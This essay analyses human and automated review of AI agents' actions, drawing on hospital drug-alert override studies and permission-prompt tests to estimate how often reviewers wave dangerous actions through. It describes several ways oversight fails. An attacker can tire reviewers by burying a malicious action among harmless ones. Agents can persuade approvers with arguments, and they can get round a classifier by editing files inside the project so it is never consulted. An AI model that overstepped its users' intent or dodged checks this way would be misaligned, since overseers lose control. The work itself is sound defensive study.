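Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this trade-off. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person, whose chance of catching a dangerous one depends on how many reviews they have already done:

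reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes until they have done 25 reviews. Their reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per review until, 40 reviews later, they catch only one dangerous action in five. It never falls below that. Turan tried three capacities on a set of 125 actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
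|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending all actions for review let more harm through than sending about two-thirds of them. Without fatigue, the best policy was to send almost all of them, because Turan treated running a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

No human reviewers took part. Turan measured how a language model scored the 125 actions, but simulated the reviewer's fatigue, the safest share of actions to send for review and the harm that got through. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way.

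The measured results depend on Turan's labels alone for which actions were dangerous. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. To catch all 83, the guard had to send nearly every safe action for review too. Turan used three language-model personas to test whether reviewers would agree on the labels. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for three or more raters) of 0.52. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

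The simulated reviewer is also much better than the people in Anthropic's test. Those testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% later, so even at their best they did slightly worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer. At those rates, about 4.3 of the five dangerous actions in the example get through when the software sends 40 requests, and 4.75 when it sends 200. If fatigue caused the decline, sending fewer requests still helps a little, but the reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions either way. A shorter queue is most useful for someone who reviews well when fresh.

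An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions, and its success rate eventually reaches about 80%. When the guard sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. But sending fewer actions protects the system only if the guard still flags the malicious one for review, because otherwise it runs without anyone seeing it.

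### Better information

Better data could prevent many irrelevant alerts without deleting the check. At Leuven, half of the most severe alerts concerned patients prescribed two blood thinners, usually because they were switching from one to the other. Pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found only 88 cases (1.1%) in which the prescriptions actually overlapped. Those cases were worth finding, because the doctors accepted the pharmacist's advice in every one. Deleting the alert would have removed the false alarms but also hidden the 88 real cases. If the software compared the prescription dates, it could remove most of the false alarms and keep the real ones.

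Another 32% of the alerts were for drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, but the software did not check the patient's heart tracing. Together, these two kinds of missing information affected about four in five of the hospital's most severe alerts.

*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* describes a randomised trial of alerts that used patients' laboratory results. Patients received a drug they should not have been given, or the wrong dose of it, in 33% of cases with the alerts and 49% with usual care. The trial compared the alerts with usual care rather than with plain alerts, and sent them to pharmacists, so it can't separate the benefit of better information from the benefit of giving it to a different person.

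Extra information also has to be where the reviewer will see it. The Leuven alerts have a "more information" button that explains the interaction and how to manage it, but 76% of the surveyed doctors had not used it in the previous three months. The share among all the hospital's doctors could be higher, because only about 11% of them answered the survey and those who ignore alerts may have been less likely to reply.

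#### Showing what an action will do

An AI permission prompt could show the effect of a command instead of its text. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, Codex showed the user a dense script for changing a single word. The user could have judged the change much more easily by seeing the word before and after. For a deletion, the prompt could list the files it would remove and show whether another copy exists.

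A preview has to show the details that could make an action harmful. In Hossain and colleagues' example, an agent sends an auditor forbidden invoice rows. A preview with only the file name and recipient would look harmless, so the reviewer would need to see some of the rows. The effects of a program that downloads and runs other code are also harder to predict, so previews are probably most useful for edits, deletions and messages.

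#### Reviewing plans and finished work

Reviewing a whole plan gives a person fewer decisions to make and more context for each. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, though not necessarily because they catch more dangerous actions.

Plans can also give overseers false confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan would be safer if the software asked for approval again whenever the agent departed from it.

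Mitchell and colleagues also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and the person examines all the changes together. It suits only work the person can still undo.

#### Making verification cheap

Reviewers are more likely to check an agent's claim if the software around the agent has already gathered the evidence. Before asking a reviewer about old branches, for example, the software could search them for changes that exist nowhere else and show the result beside the request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such automated checks for questions that need no human judgement. The software should run these checks itself rather than leave them to the agent.

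#### Testing reviewers with known answers

A reviewer who rarely meets a dangerous request gets little practice at recognising one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or canaries, in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice them. Reviewers who miss them would then take a break, change tasks or be retrained. If one real request in a thousand is dangerous, planting two dangerous test requests in every hundred would give a reviewer about 20 times as much practice.

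Anthropic's test shows that planting commands in permission prompts is practical, since the planted commands never ran. Jones and colleagues' trivia experiments suggest that giving reviewers feedback could also help, because people learned to discount a bad adviser when they saw the correct answers. Neither study tested whether planted commands make reviewers better at stopping real ones.

An organisation would learn fairly quickly how well its reviewers perform as a group, but judging one person would take longer. Someone who catches 15 of 30 planted commands could have a true catch rate between about a third and two-thirds. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such data for workplace surveillance, and that any measure can become a target. Reviewers might learn to recognise planted commands rather than real dangers.

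*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that argues for these designs without testing them. It also notes early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A design that works in an experiment could fail in practice because users turn it off.

### Giving the decision to someone else

Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across 39 studies published between 2007 and 2017. Most systems interrupted the prescriber with a pop-up. Some ranked alerts by risk, some offered a shortcut for actions such as lowering the dose, and some required prescribers to give a reason for overriding an alert.

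Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs using the 22 studies that had searched patients' charts for later changes. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them (15 studies) and 61.6% with other designs (7 studies), a statistically significant difference. When the researchers plotted acceptance by design, only matching alerts to clinical roles seemed to raise it. This mainly meant sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the doctors. Ranking alerts and requiring reasons did not appear to help.

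The evidence for pharmacists is weaker than the 39 studies suggest. It comes from visual inspection of a plot, and only four of the 22 studies sent alerts to pharmacists. Those alerts covered areas such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where doctors may already be used to pharmacists' advice.

Hussain and colleagues suggest three reasons why the arrangement might work. Advice from a pharmacist may be more polite than a large red warning. Doctors already consult pharmacists about drugs, so the advice fits their normal work. Pharmacists also filter out irrelevant alerts before they reach the doctor.

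At Leuven, pharmacists reviewed 14,320 alerts that doctors had overridden and contacted the doctor about only 453 of them (3.2%). Doctors accepted 79.2% of that advice, but had accepted only 11.8% of the original alerts. Much of the difference may be due to pharmacists choosing which alerts to raise, so they were not necessarily seven times as persuasive as the software.

Their work still led to about 359 accepted recommendations in cases where the doctor had already dismissed the alert. The service took half of a full-time post, which also covered other kinds of medication checks.

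Pharmacists' advice doesn't always work. In the Philadelphia trial, their calls to prescribers in the control group stopped few orders within the ten-minute limit.

#### Why the trials and the comparison disagree

Differences between the studies may explain why the Dutch trial seems to contradict Hussain and colleagues, who found no benefit from ranking alerts. The Dutch software changed which alerts appeared, whereas ranking can leave all of them on the screen with different labels. The Dutch researchers counted the risky combinations that patients received, while Hussain and colleagues measured how often doctors accepted advice.

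If Paterno's 100% acceptance rate came from a hard stop, it is also compatible with the comparison, because Hussain and colleagues excluded hard stops. The most likely explanation for all these results is that reducing irrelevant alerts helps, whether software or a pharmacist does it, while changing the labels on alerts does little. But the comparison included only 22 studies, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from ranking.

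#### Who could play the pharmacist's part for AI?

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a pharmacist would be someone who understands the affected system and doesn't need the task finished, such as a database administrator for deletions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not benefit from approval, which rules out the developer waiting for the agent to continue, though a small company may have nobody else to ask.

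### A second reviewer or an opposing AI

Two reviewers can catch more dangerous requests than one, but the gain depends on how good they are and whether they make the same mistakes. If each misses 40% of dangerous requests independently, only 16% will get past both. If each misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75% will still get past both, even if their mistakes are independent.

Real pairs will probably do worse than this, because some dangers are hard for everyone to see. The second reviewer may also check less carefully if they know the first has approved. To keep the two judgements separate, the software can hide the first decision until the second person has answered. The Leuven pharmacists, however, read the doctor's reason for overriding each alert. They also reviewed overrides only once a day, which would be too late for most AI actions.

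Another option is to have a second AI argue against the request, and the 2026 persuasion experiments give some reason to think this could help. The models in Costello and colleagues' study relied heavily on false statements to promote conspiracy theories, so an opponent that exposes an agent's false claims might make them much less persuasive. Jones and colleagues' models also had a slight advantage when they argued for the truth, but participants heard only one adviser at a time, so it's uncertain whether that advantage would hold in a debate.

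If an AI objects to every request, its objections alone give the reviewer no information. An objection is more useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a branch that contains unfinished work. But the reviewer then has two arguments to read, which may be too much for someone who already struggles to read one.

### Screening that ignores the agent's explanation

Anthropic's automated reviewer never sees the agent's explanation, so the agent can't use it to persuade the reviewer. In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few of these cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

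The system has two stages, and the second removes false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, about one in 90 of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with one in six for the full system. A person who reviewed only the full system's blocks would have much more reason to take each one seriously, but would never see the dangerous actions that the second stage let through.

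In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding the agent's explanation can't prevent this mistake, because the misleading evidence is in the user's words.

### What European law requires

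*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system's provider must also help the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

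Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, but that doesn't ensure that they will notice when to do so.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. *Article 14* prohibits acting on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so a second signature alone would not be enough. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match in those settings could lead to someone being detained.

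None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under *Article 113*, the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

Companies also lack detailed standards for meeting the requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared. Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway, so the companies that use them will largely decide for themselves who reviews a deletion and what that person sees.

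## What waiver rate should an AI oversight process expect?

An organisation that asks people to review an AI agent's actions needs to know what share of valid checks the reviewers will waive. A hospital's overall override rate doesn't measure this because it also counts overrides of false alarms, and it can be much higher than the rate for valid alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. Doctors overrode 93% of all the alerts, but only 15 of the 28 valid ones (54%).

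### From an override rate to a waiver rate

The share of valid checks that people waive depends on three quantities:

share of valid checks waived = (o × i) ÷ (o × i + (1 − o) × v)

Here o is the override rate, i is the share of overrides that were wrong, and v is the share of accepted alerts that were valid. The fraction divides the valid alerts that doctors overrode by all valid alerts, whether overridden or accepted.

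In the Boston practices that Slight and colleagues studied, doctors overrode 60.2% of alerts (o), and 31.9% of those overrides were wrong (i). Out of every 100 alerts, doctors therefore wrongly overrode about 19.2 and accepted 39.8. Nobody reviewed the accepted alerts, so the share of them that were valid (v) is unknown. If all of them were valid, doctors waived 19.2 of 59 valid alerts, or 33%. If only half were, doctors waived 19.2 of 39.1, or 49%.

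Since v can't be higher than 1, the share of valid alerts waived is at least 33% on these figures. Doctors who couldn't tell valid alerts from false ones would override both at the same rate, so that share would equal the overall override rate of 60%. If doctors do at least as well as chance, the Boston answer therefore lies between 33% and roughly 60%.

The same limits can be worked out for other alerts:

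| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged wrong | Valid alerts waived: lowest | Valid alerts waived: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, drug interactions | 60.2% | 31.9% | 33% | 60% |
| Boston, kidney function | 78.2% | 70.6% | 72% | 78% |
| Leuven, very severe interactions | 88.2% | 3.2% | 19% | 88% |
| Seoul, mostly doses | 92.9% | 4.2% | 36% | 93% |

The kidney figures come from Cho and colleagues. The Leuven figures are based on those of Van De Sijpe and colleagues, and use overrides that led a pharmacist to contact the doctor as a proxy for wrong overrides.

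Seoul is the only row where researchers also reviewed the accepted alerts. Of the 27 alerts that doctors didn't override, 13 were valid, so v was about one half. Assuming that every accepted alert was valid would have given 36% instead of the measured 54%. The 54% is uncertain because it rests on only 28 valid alerts, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 36 to 70%. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were valid, and the sample came from 20 frequently overridden alerts that appeared on the screen without requiring a response. Even so, the Seoul result is a good reason to treat the "lowest" column as optimistic.

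### Why the hospital range is so wide

O'Sullivan and colleagues found a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts, but the share of overrides judged wrong ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across the studies in their review. If every accepted alert was valid, doctors waived between 11% and 78% of valid alerts. The 11% is hard to believe because it assumes that doctors accepted one alert in five and never accepted a false one. If only half of the accepted alerts were valid, the lower figure would rise to 20%.

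Most of the spread comes from i, and much of the spread in i comes from what reviewers count as a mistake. The Boston interaction alerts alone can produce three quite different answers, even with v fixed at 1:

- Slight and colleagues' first screening judged 31.9% of overrides wrong, which gives 33%.
- Counting overrides as wrong when the chart didn't support the doctor's stated reason raises i to 57%, which gives 46%.
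- The other Boston panel listed by Poly and colleagues judged 88% of overrides wrong, which gives 57%.

The uncertainty in the pooled override rate matters less. With i set to Slight and colleagues' 31.9%, the answer ranges from 46% to 68% across the pooled rate's 95% interval of 73.0 to 86.7%.

An override rate also depends on which alerts the system raises. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital where pharmacists revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray in April 2024. The old rule had flagged two to four prescriptions a month, and the new one flagged 3,022 in May. Doctors usually corrected these, so the share of all flagged prescriptions that they didn't issue rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. That share could have risen without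 doctors becoming any more careful about other drugs.

The type of stop made an even larger difference in Shanghai. Doctors went ahead with 99% of prescriptions that set off a simple reminder, 46% where they had to revise the prescription or document a reason, and 3% where the software required a revision. Each type of stop covered different rules, so the stops don't explain the whole gap, and these percentages include false alarms. Still, an organisation that uses a hospital override rate without checking which type of stop produced it could be wrong by a factor of 30.

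### The direct figure for AI

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the testers approved 86% of the planted commands. This rate needs no conversion because every planted command was dangerous. People protecting their own projects might approve fewer dangerous commands, but they might also approve more if the danger is less clear or an agent argues for the command.

Dangerous requests are rare in everyday work, which is one reason to take the 86% more seriously than the lower figures from smaller studies. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that this happens even to trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when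 the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Judging a command is different from spotting a knife on an X-ray, but bad requests were common in the smaller AI studies, so their approval rates probably understate how often people would approve requests in everyday work.

Reviewers' attention may also fade quickly after they see an agent fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a defect silently. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are tiny, and fixing a defect is different from refusing a command, but people reviewing an agent that is nearly always right will see few failures to keep them alert.

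What the prompt shows can pull the rate down. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information about the same kinds of request:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
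| The same facts, assembled to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance. The best design also took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, or about 47 hours over 10,000 requests. A company can spare that time, but a developer who wants to get on with the work probably can't. Half of these requests were unsafe, so the 24% would probably rise if unsafe requests were rare.

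### Adding persuasion

No experiment has measured how much an agent's arguments raise the approval rate for dangerous commands, so any figure for this effect is an assumption. If the arguments tripled the odds of approval, the Boston estimate would rise from 33% to 59% (odds of about 0.48 to 1 becoming 1.45 to 1), and the testers' rate would rise from 86% to 95% (6.4 to 1 becoming 19 to 1).

The multiplier is illustrative, but it isn't extravagant. In the trivia experiment by Jones and colleagues, 17% of participants gave up a correct answer after a bare hint and 42% after a conversation, an odds ratio of about 3.5. The design of the permission system can make a similar difference with no persuasion at all. Yan had one group decide on every action, and let another group write rules in advance for what the agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. The first group approved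 40% of overreaching actions. The second approved 67% of those that their own rules sent back to them, an odds ratio of about 3. (The second group saw only the actions it had chosen to be asked about, so the comparison isn't clean.)

Other multipliers give these results:

| Approval without argument | Odds × 1.5 | Odds × 3 | Odds × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| 86% | 91% | 95% | 97% |

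A single multiplier may overstate the effect on the testers. Raising approval from 86% to 95% would mean reversing nearly two-thirds of the refusals, and testers who refused an obviously dangerous command that most others approved may be unusually hard to persuade. An agent's explanation could even lower the approval rate by revealing a danger that the reviewer had overlooked.

### A year of 10,000 requests

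Suppose a team's agents make 10,000 requests a year, about 40 per working day, and 50 of the yearly total are dangerous. With human review alone, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead is 50 times the approval rate. An automated screen that catches 89% of dangerous requests before a person sees them, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test, would miss about 5.5 of the 50.

Reviewers catch their usual share of those 5.5 if their errors are independent of the screen's, but none if they miss the same things the screen does.

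| Dangerous requests reviewers approve | Get through with human review alone | With the screen, independent failures | With the screen, failures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Boston estimate) | 16 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 59% (Boston estimate with persuasion) | 30 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 86% (Anthropic's testers) | 43 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 95% (testers with persuasion) | 48 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

Independence barely matters for reviewers who approve almost everything, because they add little to the screen either way. Good reviewers could cut the remaining harm by two-thirds if their misses are independent of the screen's, or not at all if they miss everything it misses. In Anthropic's test, people and the classifier both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, which scales to 5.2 out of 50, between the 4.8 expected if their misses were independent and the maximum of 5.5.

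The table assumes that the screen's blocks are final. Suppose instead that a person reviews each blocked request and can waive the block, while everything else runs automatically. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. At that rate, about 38 of the 44.5 blocked requests would go ahead. Adding the 5.5 that the screen missed, 43 or 44 dangerous actions would get through, so the team would be no better off than with human review alone. Real reviewers would probably do better, since the testers saw no warning and a block is a reason to look harder. But even if they waived only 33% of the blocks, about 20 dangerous actions would get through, compared with 5.5 if blocks were final.

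The 89% is also uncertain. The classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions in Anthropic's March test, which would let 8.5 of the 50 past the screen. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, in which Claude Code was given 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents could often get the same result by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allowed without consulting the classifier. The classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

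If all 50 dangerous requests were of that kind, about 40 would get past the screen. If the screen and the reviewers fail independently, reviewers who approve 86% would then let through 35, and reviewers who approve 33% would let through 13. Not all ordinary work is ambiguous, however, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. After a round of attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on those attacks and a fresh set fell from 12% to 7%. But those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to an agent that misjudges what its user wanted.

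For this team, the result depends most on the screen's miss rate and on whether its blocks are final. The persuasion multiplier matters less when reviewers already perform poorly, adding about 4 dangerous actions a year at an 86% approval rate, compared with about 13 at 33%. Four times as many dangerous requests as assumed would produce four times as many failures, even if reviewers stayed just as careful.

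### Routine prompts and rare, serious checks

People will probably waive 55 to 95% of valid checks on routine permission prompts, with a best guess of about 85%. The lower end is Hossain and colleagues' result for a short description. The upper end is the rate for Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, and the persuasion multiplier gives the same figure. This range is a judgement based on very different studies, not a statistical interval. Yan's participants waived only 40%, but many of the overreaching actions in that study, such as buying travel insurance, were more unwanted than dangerous.

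The waiver rate for rare, serious checks is harder to estimate. If the reviewer sees few of them, gets the relevant evidence and can still dismiss them without anyone else's approval, a fair range for the rate is 25 to 90%, with a best guess of about half. Hossain and colleagues' best design suggests the lower end. Three figures fall near the middle: the Boston estimate that assumes half the accepted alerts were valid (49%), the Seoul measurement (54%) and the Boston estimate that includes persuasion (59%).

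The upper end is so high because providers don't always take care with alerts labeled severe. In the hospital that Edrees and colleagues studied, providers overrode 87% of the most severe interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 192 of the 193 overrides wrong. By the formula, providers waived at least 87% of the valid alerts. The most severe alerts appeared among thousands of less serious ones.

An AI team could make its serious checks less likely to be waived by keeping them separate from the routine ones. In the example year, a screen that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, as Anthropic's did in March, would block about 40 harmless requests and 44 or 45 dangerous ones. A reviewer who saw only those blocks would get fewer than two a week. About half would be valid, compared with 7% of the reviewed alerts in the Seoul emergency department.

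Planted test requests might lower the rate further, but they would have to resemble the real dangers. When Becker and colleagues planted known targets in a search for rare letters and gave feedback on them, people found more of the real targets. They improved mainly at finding the kind of letter that was planted most often. A reviewer who practises on planted deletions may therefore get better at stopping deletions but still approve a command that publishes a password.

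If the software doesn't let the reviewer waive the check, the rate should fall to a few per cent, as it did for Shanghai's mandatory level. That figure covers only the requests that reach the check. An agent that edits a file to get the same result, as in Ji and colleagues' tests, never triggers the check.
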